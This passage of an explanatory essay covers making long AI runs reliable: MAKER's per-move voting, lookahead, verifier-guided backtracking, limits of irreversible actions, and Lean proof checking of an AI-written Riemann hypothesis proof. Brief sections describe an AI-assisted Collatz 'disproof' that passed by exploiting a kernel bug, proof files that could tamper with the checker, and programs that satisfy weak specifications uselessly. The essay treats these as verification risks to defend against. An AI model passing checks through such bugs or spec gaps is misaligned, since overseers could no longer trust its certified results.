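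The system, called MAKER, calls the model separately for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a procedure. Under this procedure, the model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve that disk, and otherwise makes the only legal move with another disk. The reply must give the move and the resulting position, and the program passes both to the next call. The prompt includes nothing else from earlier replies, so the model has no record of past mistakes to imitate, unlike the models in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment.

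For each move, the program collects replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. It discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format. Ordinary software counts the votes and practically never miscounts, so MAKER doesn't have the error floor that von Neumann's voting component created.

### What a lead of k votes is worth

Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and otherwise goes to a single wrong answer. If the right answer wins, the votes form some sequence with j wrong votes and j + k right ones, which has probability p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Changing every vote in that sequence to its opposite gives one in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(j+k) × p^j. The first probability is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second, whatever j is. The right answer is therefore (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win overall. One of the two answers eventually wins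 with probability 1, so the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The chance of a perfect run is this number raised to the power of the number of steps. The table gives the results for 1,048,575 steps with p = 0.99.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision per step | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
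| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% | 5.1 |

Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, so it also allows a run about 99 times as long at the same overall risk. More generally, the chance of any wrong decision in s steps is at most s × ((1 − p)/p)^k. To keep this below δ, it is enough that

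k ≥ ln(s/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p)).

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With p = 0.99 and a 5% risk of failure, a million steps need a lead of 4 and a trillion steps need 7.

For any fixed k, an endless run is still certain to fail eventually, because the risk per step stays constant. But if k grows during the run, and equals 2 + 2 log₉₉ i at step i, rounded up, the risk at that step is at most 1/(9,801 × i²). These risks add up to less than 0.0002 over infinitely many steps, so the chance of never failing is above 99.98%. The required lead would be 2 at the first step and only 9 at the millionth. This is one of the few ways to keep the sum of the risks finite by design, though it assumes that p stays at 0.99 forever and that the vote counter never fails.

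Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula also explains why MAKER assigns a single move to each call. A call that had to produce 1,000 moves would hardly ever get all of them right, so matching votes would be very rare. The whole task would then cost more than 10,000 times as much, according to the formula.

### The million-step run

To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues estimated each candidate's error rate on a random sample of moves, then calculated the vote lead needed for a 95% chance of a perfect run. These are some of the projections in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*.

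| Model | Error rate per move | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |

Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without built-in reasoning. An open model that made 16 times as many errors would have been the cheapest choice, but they found OpenAI's service more dependable for millions of calls. They drew the first vote for each move at a temperature of 0 and later votes at 0.1, and limited each reply to 750 tokens.

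At an error rate of 0.22%, using one call per move would have produced about 2,300 mistakes. With k = 3, the formula gives a 98.9% chance of a perfect run. The actual run completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Almost all the moves needed only the first few votes, and the number still undecided fell exponentially after that.

### When the same step keeps going wrong

The formula requires independent votes, and separate calls with the same prompt and temperature are nearly independent because each is a fresh random draw. The assumption that every step has the same p is less secure. An average error rate of 0.22% could also come from a model that always gets the same 0.22% of moves wrong and never fails on the rest. Voting would then correct none of the 2,300 mistakes, however large k was.

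Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves. No move went wrong both times, but a sample of this size can only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.03% of moves are hopeless, which would still allow some 300 in the full puzzle. The 98.9% figure therefore depended on an assumption that the calibration could not fully test. None of the puzzle's other 1,038,575 moves turned out to be hopeless, though they included a hard one.

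At move 10,241, the correct answer needed 18 votes to get three ahead. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the wrong replies, the model read one peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk instead of disk 2, and concluded that disk 13 could go there. Some wrong replies put disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, which split the wrong votes between two answers and probably helped the right one win.

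One such move can matter more than all the others together. If the right answer has a 60% chance at a single step and faces one rival, voting until one answer leads by 3 still picks the wrong answer 23% of the time, and reducing that to 1% takes a lead of 12. If the right answer has only a 40% chance, extra votes make the result worse, because it wins 23% of the time with a lead of 3 and less than 2% with a lead of 10. The right answer has to be more likely than each rival, but it does not need a majority if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

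Discarding suspicious replies helps with these shared errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model missed that disk 1 was on top of disk 2, counted three legal moves instead of one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Such replies were too rare to change the average error rate much. But when Meyerson and colleagues repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than independent errors would explain.

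Other Hanoi tests give mixed evidence on how evenly errors are spread. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) had models write out many moves in one response, and found that accuracy fell with length as it would if small random errors accumulated. In a pilot for *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), however, 68 of 148 failed runs first went wrong at the same step, where the model misapplied the rule. Average accuracy can fall smoothly even when failures cluster like this, so a count of failures at each step is more useful to anyone planning to use votes.

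Votes can also fail together for reasons outside the prompt, such as a faulty server that handles all of them. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) represents this with a shared-failure state that occurs with probability q and changes every voter's error rate at once. If q is one in a million per step and most votes in that state agree on a wrong answer, the million-step task has only about a 35% chance of success, even with a very large k.

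Using different models for the votes might reduce shared errors, but probably would not remove them. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured how often open models from different families make the same mistakes. At most of the measured correlations, a vote among infinitely many voters, each right 80% of the time, would still be wrong 21% to 90% as often as a single voter.

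MAKER's guarantee is a conditional theorem that depends on a measured accuracy. For a fixed number of steps, if every step has accuracy of at least p against a single rival answer and the votes are independent, the run is perfect with at least the calculated probability. The theorem needs a lower limit on accuracy at the worst step, but Meyerson and colleagues measured the average accuracy beforehand. Their successful run does not supply that limit for future runs. Taken alone, one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%. The votes on individual moves are much better evidence, but they apply only to this model, prompt and puzzle.

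### A shorter puzzle that defeats voting

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested step-by-step voting on Checkers Jumping. Red and blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and the player must swap the two colours by sliding and jumping. With n checkers of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in the Hanoi experiment, the prompt gave the strategy and each call made one move. The table shows how often the reasoning model o4-mini solved the puzzle in 50 attempts.

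| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting, k = 3 | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting had enabled a weaker model to complete a million moves, but here it failed within 200. o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but in puzzles with 12 or more checkers it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. It usually chose the right move and then miscopied the board, leaving out one checker from a long row of the same colour. The newer GPT-5.2 had the same kind of trouble in larger puzzles. On the Hanoi puzzle, where every disk has its own number, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move tested, with up to 12 disks.

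Pushkin and Abbé propose a remedy, also called LEAD, that starts with ordinary votes and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before it. The program keeps only the predictions that match the moves already made, and collects votes from them until one answer leads by 3.

This works because a step's difficulty depends partly on the prompt. When GPT-5.2 started from the position before its hardest move in the 15-checker puzzle, it got that move right half the time. When it started two or three moves earlier and reached the same position by itself, it got the move right in every sample. Votes that start from different positions are less likely to repeat the same mistake. The hard moves also differed considerably between models, which suggests that mixing models would help more here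 than the committee study implies.

Lookahead uses many more tokens, however. On the 13-checker puzzle, o4-mini used about 460,000 tokens per attempt with single calls, 1.5 million with voting and 7 million with LEAD. On the largest puzzle, with 17 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 could cast 17 identical wrong votes so often that almost no attempt would have succeeded, and Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of initial votes to 70. LEAD moves the point at which voting fails, but no theorem shows that the right answer leads at every step.

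The models could not use tools in either experiment. In practice, a program should update the board, which would remove most of o4-mini's errors in Checkers Jumping. Voting is more useful for decisions that ordinary code cannot make, but p is harder to measure for those decisions.

### Tasks without a ready-made list of steps

In both puzzles, people supplied the procedure and divided the work into moves. Cognizant, whose AI lab led the work on MAKER, describes the system in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) as executing "a known plan" and names planning and idea generation as the next step.

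Meyerson and colleagues ran a small first test of this on multiplication. Agents propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine their answers. Other agents vote on the proposals, and the system splits the resulting problems again, down to a fixed depth. Agents then solve the smallest problems and vote on how to combine the results. With gpt-4.1-mini in every role, accuracy rose with the number of votes, reaching 100% for products of two five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit numbers.

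The voting formula does not cover this version, in which agents choose how to decompose the problem, because the number of steps is unknown in advance and different kinds of step have different error rates. A problem can also have several good decompositions, so there may be no single right answer to vote for. If the agents choose a bad decomposition, the result will be wrong even if they execute every later step perfectly. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives a more general theory, but it does not cover this version either, because its theorems concern deterministic cross-checks and MAKER relies on repeated random draws.

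Open-ended answers cause a further problem because correct ones may not match. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting over five samples improved results on a set of short programming tasks by only 2 percentage points. One reason is that correct programs written in different ways can split the vote. With prose, the vote would usually split, since two good next paragraphs almost never have the same wording. Meyerson and colleagues suggest asking a language model whether two answers are equivalent, but that model's mistakes would then affect every vote, as the failures of von Neumann's voting component did.

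MAKER also needs a compact record of everything that matters for the next step. In the Hanoi puzzle, three short lists of numbers and the previous move are enough. For a novel or a research project, the record would have to be a summary, and if it omits a detail that a later chapter needs, all the voters will be missing it.

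## Backtracking with an imperfect checker

When good answers differ in wording, a program can score each candidate instead of counting matching votes. A process verifier scores unfinished text, so the program can reject a bad step before the model builds on it. Trained verifiers make mistakes, but the program can provably keep those mistakes from accumulating by sometimes deleting the last step it generated, provided the scores are never too far off.

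### Scoring one step at a time

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an ideal process verifier, which accepts a partial text exactly when some continuation of it meets the requirement. The simplest way to use one is to sample a token, keep it if the verifier accepts the extended text, and otherwise sample again.

In their example, a generator writes D random bits and only the all-zeros string is acceptable. A program that checks only finished strings needs 2^D attempts on average. For 20 bits, that is about 21 million calls to the generator and a million to the verifier. Checking after every bit takes two tries per bit on average, or 40 calls each to the generator and the verifier for 20 bits.

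With a perfect verifier, the program never has to go back, because every text it has accepted can still be completed. An imperfect verifier accepts some faulty segments. Suppose that 10% of a model's new segments are faulty, and that the verifier accepts 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 proposed segments, the program keeps 810 sound ones and 20 faulty ones, so 2.4% of what it keeps is faulty, about a quarter of the rate without checking. The chance that every segment in a text is sound still falls exponentially with length, from 78% for 10 segments to 9% for 100.

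Botta and colleagues therefore let the program backtrack. After a rejection, it erases the last B tokens, rewrites them by greedy decoding and continues. It can do this at most Q times, after which it keeps whatever the model writes. A text of D tokens thus takes at most D + QB calls to the generator and D calls to the verifier. In tests where a CodeLlama model wrote test cases for Python functions, backtracking improved accuracy, variety and efficiency. The paper's theorems assume a perfect verifier, though, so they don't cover this backtracking rule.

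### A walk that can delete its last step

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a value. If the finished text will either pass or fail a final check, the value V of a partial text is the probability that the model would pass by continuing from there. A program with exact values can choose each step with weight

p(step) × V(text with that step added),

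and its outputs then have exactly the distribution of the model's own acceptable outputs. This corrects the bias of grammar masks. In the earlier example of records that begin with A or B, the weights are 0.9 × 0.01 for A and 0.1 × 1 for B, so B gets its correct share of 92%.

Exact values are rarely available, and small errors in them add up. Suppose a model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a text is acceptable if it contains no c. On average, half the letters in acceptable texts should be a. If the verifier overrates every text ending in a by 10%, the program writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. The difference is hard to notice in 100 letters, but in 10,000 letters a correct sampler writes more than 5,100 a's about 2% of the time, while this one does so more than 99% of the time.

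The algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB, treats the partial texts as a tree. The empty text is the root, each possible next step is a branch, and the complete texts of H steps are the leaves. Ordinary generation only moves outward from the root. VGB can also move back by deleting the last step. If V̂ is the verifier's estimate of the value, the possible moves have these weights:

- delete the last step: V̂(current text)
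- add a step: p(step) × V̂(text with that step added)

The program picks a move at random in proportion to its weight. (In the version with the proof, it also makes no move half the time, for technical reasons.) In the three-letter example, a text ending in b loses its last letter with probability 48.8%, gains an a with probability 26.8% and gains a b with probability 24.4%. A text ending in a loses its last letter with probability 51.2%. The verifier's error makes the program both add and delete the letter a too often, and the two effects cancel.

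To see why they cancel exactly, let P(text) be the probability that the model writes a text unaided. If we multiply all the weights at each text by P(text), the weight for adding a step becomes P × V̂ of the longer text, which is also the weight for deleting that step. In the long run, a random walk whose weights match in both directions visits each text in proportion to the total weight of the moves available there. A complete text has only one move, the deletion of its last step, so the walk visits it in proportion to P(text) × V̂(text). This doesn't depend on the scores of unfinished texts, and it gives the right distribution if the final check is exact.

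The walk generalises one that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989, which used approximate counts of a problem's solutions to draw nearly unbiased random samples of them.

### What the guarantee costs

That argument describes the long run, and the main theorem limits how long it takes. It assumes an exact final check, and that the score of every unfinished text is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. Leaving out constants and logarithms of H, the number of moves needed is

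H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × ln(1/δ).

The distribution of complete texts then gives every event a probability within δ of the correct one. Verifier error therefore makes generation slower but not less accurate. If scores can be wrong by a factor of two, the time bound is 16 times larger than with perfect scores.

The walk needs on the order of H² moves to get H steps from where it began because it deletes so often. When the scores are accurate, the weight for deleting equals the combined weight of all possible additions, so the walk goes back about as often as forward. It may also stop at an unfinished text, since the theorem guarantees a complete one only with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). Repeating the walk until it succeeds takes on the order of H³ moves in total, so a text twice as long takes about eight times the work. A known modification reduces this to H², and Rohatgi and colleagues suspect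 that algorithms of this type can't do better.

This takes more computation than a single run of H steps, but much less than generating whole texts until one passes. In the three-letter example, a random text of 100 letters has about one chance in 4 × 10^17 of containing no c, while 100³ is a million.

A second theorem drops the exact final check and limits only the average error, taken over correct outputs. Its promise is much weaker. Apart from a share δ of the correct outputs, the walk produces each one with at least

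δ / (48H(1 + ε)²)

of its proper probability. With perfect scores, 100 steps and δ = 0.1, that is one part in 48,000, and the bound on the number of moves grows like H⁵. A program could still generate many candidates and keep the best, but it would need a reliable final check to choose among them.

Both theorems fix the length in advance, so neither applies to an endless run. The target is also only the model's own output, filtered by the final check. If that check covers only format, the walk will produce well-formed loops as often as the model would have written them.

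### Tests on short texts

Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings of matched brackets, 80% square and 20% round. They then had it complete strings with an unusual start of 16 round brackets. They trained a verifier on 10,000 of these completions and drew 3,000 completions with each method, without an exact final check. "Steps" counts the tokens a method tried or the moves it made for one output of 17 tokens.

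| Method | Correct | Different correct strings | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Step-by-step scoring | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Always taking the highest-scoring candidate was slightly more accurate than VGB, but it kept producing the same few strings. Adding momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, cut the number of steps by four fifths. On 12 difficult openings, this time with an exact final check, plain VGB placed its opening brackets closer to the correct distribution than step-by-step scoring did on all 12. Its average error was 0.25, compared with 0.39 for step-by-step scoring, but the version with momentum lost this advantage.

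Another task tested late feedback. The output consisted of blocks of four or five bits. The second-to-last bit determined whether a block was acceptable, but this became obvious only after the last bit. A verifier that has learned only the obvious part can't help choose the second-to-last bit. Step-by-step scoring then chooses wrongly half the time, so it gets through ten blocks in one attempt out of 1,024. VGB can delete two bits and try again. It reached acceptable outputs faster than step-by-step scoring at most stages of the verifier's training, and its advantage grew with the length of the output. The theorem does not cover this case, because a score above zero for text that can no longer become acceptable is wrong by an infinite factor.

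VGB can also work without a trained verifier. Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B for a 32-token sentence without the letter e, which the model managed unaided in 6 of 10,000 attempts. An ordinary mask, which forbids every token containing an e and never backtracks, produced one sentence that misspelled "hamburgers" as "hamburgars". VGB used the same check plus a fixed guess at the chance of going wrong at each token. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than the mask's.

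The longest output in these tests was 50 tokens. The practical version also stops at the first complete text it reaches, which saves time but can bias the output, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to this version.

### Erasing whole segments

Other methods erase larger pieces of text, without the matching weights that the proof for VGB relies on. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) presents E³RL, a method that builds erasure into reinforcement learning. E³RL divides an answer into segments and scores the uncertainty of each from the entropy of the model's predictions, including its peak and how sharply it fluctuates. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program erases the segment and samples another. The threshold rises with each attempt, and after a maximum number of attempts the program accepts the segment whatever its score.

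Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained with E³RL on 51,000 mathematics problems and tested on seven benchmarks, with accuracy averaged over 32 attempts per problem. E³RL had the highest average on all seven at both sizes. On the 2026 AIME, a competition for school students, the smaller model scored 48.5%, compared with 44.5% for the best rival training method, and the larger one scored 51.3%, compared with 50.8%. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was sometimes lower than a rival's, so the method mostly made correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already solve. These scores measure the whole training method and don't show how often an erased segment was wrong or how often its replacement was right.

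*Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (Li, Channing and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARS, a program meant to reduce false statements in long answers. SHARS tests each segment with a detector and replaces those that seem unfounded, so that later text builds only on segments that have passed. The detector measures semantic uncertainty, which is high when the model's answers to the same question disagree in meaning. Li and colleagues report that the answers contain substantially fewer false statements and at least as much information as before.

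The research-summary site Papernotes gives second-hand figures for the experiments. On FactScore, a benchmark that checks individual claims, the share of supported claims rose from 52.4% to 73.5% for Qwen3-32B, and to 78.4% with a stricter setting. The stricter version answered only 82.4% of the questions, because the program stops when several new sentences in a row fail the check. It also used roughly 10 to 50 times as much computation as greedy decoding. Given one false and one true statement, the detector would rate the false one as more doubtful about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

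A filter like this can improve a text considerably, but more than a fifth of the claims still lacked support. Since nothing later deletes a claim that has passed the filter, the earlier calculation with 100 segments applies.

### Can anyone score an unfinished text?

VGB's guarantee depends on how accurate the verifier is, and ordinary training may not make it accurate enough. Developers usually let the model finish many texts, record which ones pass, and train the verifier to predict the result. This makes the verifier accurate on average over what the model normally writes. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that average accuracy is not sufficient. If the model seldom writes promising beginnings, the verifier can be useless on all of them and still have a tiny average error.

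Small absolute errors are not sufficient either. A beginning with a one-in-a-million chance of ending well differs in value from a hopeless one by only a millionth. A small absolute error can hide that difference, but the walk depends on it. If the verifier wrongly gives a promising beginning a score of zero, the walk can never enter it. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open the question of when standard training meets their conditions.

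The difficulty can be fundamental. Botta and colleagues illustrate this with the knapsack problem, which asks for a selection from a list of numbers that adds up to a given total. A finished selection is easy to check by adding it up. But a perfect process verifier would have to decide whether a partial selection can still reach the total, which is the original problem again, and no known method solves it quickly in every case.

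Backtracking partly answers this, because the verifier doesn't have to detect a mistake immediately. In the bracket task, the first mistake with step-by-step scoring often came between the fourth and eighth of 17 tokens, and the average score fell soon afterwards, well before the end. But late detection helps only if the verifier's input covers enough of the text. In the Python task, backtracking stopped improving accuracy when the verifier received only the model's internal vector for the latest token, rather than an average over all the generated tokens.

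Measuring a model's uncertainty takes less work than training a verifier, but it is a questionable way to detect errors. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) split long answers into separate claims and checked them with Google Search. The model's output probabilities and entropy did not reliably beat guessing at separating true claims from false ones. But Papernotes reports that SHARS still reached 70.1% when it used plain token entropy, so the signal may be more useful in some procedures than in others. Long runs can also fall into repetition loops, where entropy is almost zero, so a rule that erases uncertain segments would accept every copy.

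### Actions that cannot be taken back

All these methods assume that deleting text undoes its effects. When an agent has sent an email or paid a bill, deleting the text from its context removes the record of the action but doesn't reverse it. VGB's proof also fails in such cases, because it requires every step to be reversible. In the bracket task, VGB's walk took 393 moves to produce 17 tokens, which means about 188 deletions, so an agent that acted on each step as it wrote it would have to reverse most of its actions.

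The practical answer is to separate drafting from acting. A program can backtrack over a plan, work on a copy of the files, or hold an email until the whole draft has passed its final check. Once it takes an irreversible action, it can no longer backtrack past that point. The risk of a serious mistake in one of these actions therefore still builds up over a long run, however well the program backtracks between them. The program can repair such a mistake only through further actions, such as a correction or a refund, and whether a repair is possible depends on the world outside the text.

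## Long proofs certified by a computer

A trained verifier sometimes accepts bad text, so any guarantee based on one depends on how often this happens. Mathematics has a much stricter verifier called a proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. In November 2026, several proof checkers accepted an AI-written proof 17 million lines long.

### How Lean checks a proof

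Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. This is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line states that for any propositions p and q, if "p and q" holds, then so does "q and p". The letter h stands for a proof of "p and q". In the second line, h.right is the proof of q contained in h, and h.left is the proof of p. The rule And.intro joins two proofs into a proof of both statements, in the order given. The result is a proof of "q and p", as the first line requires, so Lean accepts it. If h.left and h.right were swapped, the second line would prove "p and q", and Lean would reject it.

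Lean's kernel makes this comparison. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes it as a small trusted component that has to check every proof. The software around it can be large and unreliable. For example, Lean's home page shows a proof that factorials are always positive, which calls an automatic search procedure named "grind". An error in grind does no harm, because grind has to give the kernel a full proof. The same is true of a language model, because the kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who or what wrote it and how many failed attempts came before.

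When Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's rules and axioms in every case, including cases nobody has tried. But Lean doesn't check whether the theorem's name matches its statement, so an author could rename "swap" to "riemann_hypothesis" and Lean would still accept it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one. It also advises readers to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious.

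### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it only as Lean code, in 175,187 files that would fill about 340,000 pages at 50 lines to a page.

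The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, has nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Nobody had read the 17 million lines. Computers checked the proof, while people concentrated on the assumptions that a proof checker does not test.

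They first checked the statement being proved. In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib the year before, so nobody had adapted it to suit this proof. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

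The statement also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which an author could have altered in his own copy. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) therefore compares the 8,322 Mathlib files behind the proof with the official ones and finds them byte-for-byte identical.

Axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof, need a separate check because any author can add one. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, which the kernel would accept. Sutherland listed the axioms on which the proof depends and found only Lean's three standard ones: the axiom of choice, a rule that makes two statements equal if each implies the other, and a rule for treating equivalent objects as equal.

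Lean files can also run programs while they compile, so a file written to deceive might tamper with the checker. The communities avoided this by exporting the proof as about 62 gigabytes of plain data and running several independently written checkers on it. All of them accepted the proof, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. The fastest checker in Sutherland's records, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

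On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. It proves the same five theorems, including the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the short version compiled, used only the three standard axioms and passed six different kernels in a five-hour run. The rewrite required no more trust than the original, because the same checks would have caught any mistake that broke the proof.

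People still cannot read the argument from beginning to end, which shows that a text can be known to be correct before anyone finds it coherent. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions in classical terms but proves none of them outright.

### Who checks the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof was invalid and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. It also passed a second checker because the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the fault.

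Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) is sceptical about second checkers, reporting no known case in which one caught an error that had passed a kernel. That is a fair point, but the record is short. According to Breitner, people had found very few such bugs before 2026, when AI models became good at finding them.

Since then Lean has gained checkers that come with correctness proofs. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof assumes set theory is consistent and does not rule out bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. To guard against such bugs, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, a different programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The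 same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

The proof also does not ensure that con-leche accepts every valid argument. An older version declined the Riemann proof because it did not support one kind of definition, but the newer version accepted it.

### A guarantee about the result

Lean's guarantee applies to the finished file, so the theorem holds even if the model looped, drifted or contradicted itself while writing the proof. The checker rejects faulty lines, and the model can try again.

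Long proofs also consist of many short ones. Once the kernel has accepted a lemma, a smaller result on the way to the main theorem, a later mistake cannot make it false, and later proofs can use it without repeating the argument. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a project in which Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. The code contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, according to a technical report by Anthropic. Errors do not compound here as LeCun described, since no accepted lemma can rest on a false one. However, a model can still prove thousands of true lemmas that do not help prove the main theorem.

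Lean doesn't guarantee that a run will finish. In principle, a program can list every possible proof in order of length and check each one. If the theorem has a proof, the program will eventually find it, but nobody can know in advance how long that will take. If there is no proof, the search never ends. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell these two cases apart, and this limit applies to any system that searches for proofs, however capable.

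One success also does not guarantee another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, summarises Alpöge's timeline, which starts with an OpenAI result on 6 October and ends with the finished theorem on 16 November. No proof checker could have shown in October that the work would succeed. A developer can promise to release only what the checker accepts and to report failure at a deadline. Users would then never receive a false proof, but they might receive no proof at all.

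### Programs with proofs

The same method works for software. Someone writes a specification, a formal statement of what a program must do, and a proof shows that the program meets it for every possible input. Such a proof can cover a program that never stops, which no finite set of tests could do.

Published success rates for AI-written verified code are already out of date, but they show improvement. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and DafnyBench consists of 782 Dafny programs without the hints that help the verifier. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Opus restored enough hints in 68% of the programs when the benchmark appeared. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a later evaluation in which the best single model succeeded on about 89% of the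 programs. For about 96% of the programs, at least one model succeeded.

Writing a whole program and its proof from a specification is harder. The Vericoding benchmark, released in 2025, contains more than 12,000 such tasks, and the success rate in Lean at release was only 27%. The checker rejected the other 73% of attempts, so nobody would have received a faulty program with a certificate attached. Success rates are probably much higher now, given that Claude has since written con-leche and its proof.

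Most working software has proofs for only a small part of what it does. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete blogging site written in Lean. Its developer proved a few properties and relied on ordinary tests for the rest.

A long-running agent could benefit similarly from a verified harness. One could prove, for instance, that the harness restores the original instructions at every reset and never makes a payment above a set limit. Both properties would hold whatever the model wrote, but they would not ensure that the model followed the instructions or spent the money sensibly.

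### When the specification is wrong

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, so it doesn't guarantee anything the specification leaves out. For example, if the specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

| Specification | A useless program that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Always return an empty list |
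| The output is in ascending order and as long as the input | Return the right number of zeros |
| The output is in ascending order and contains exactly the items of the input | Try every possible order until one is sorted |

The last program always gives the right answer, but a list of 20 items has about 2.4 quintillion possible orders. The specification would also have to limit the running time to exclude this program.

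Mathematical statements go wrong in the same way. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A misstatement that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it.

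Code can also prove something other than the result it accompanies. Xena found that for about 38 of 290 mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code might assume so.

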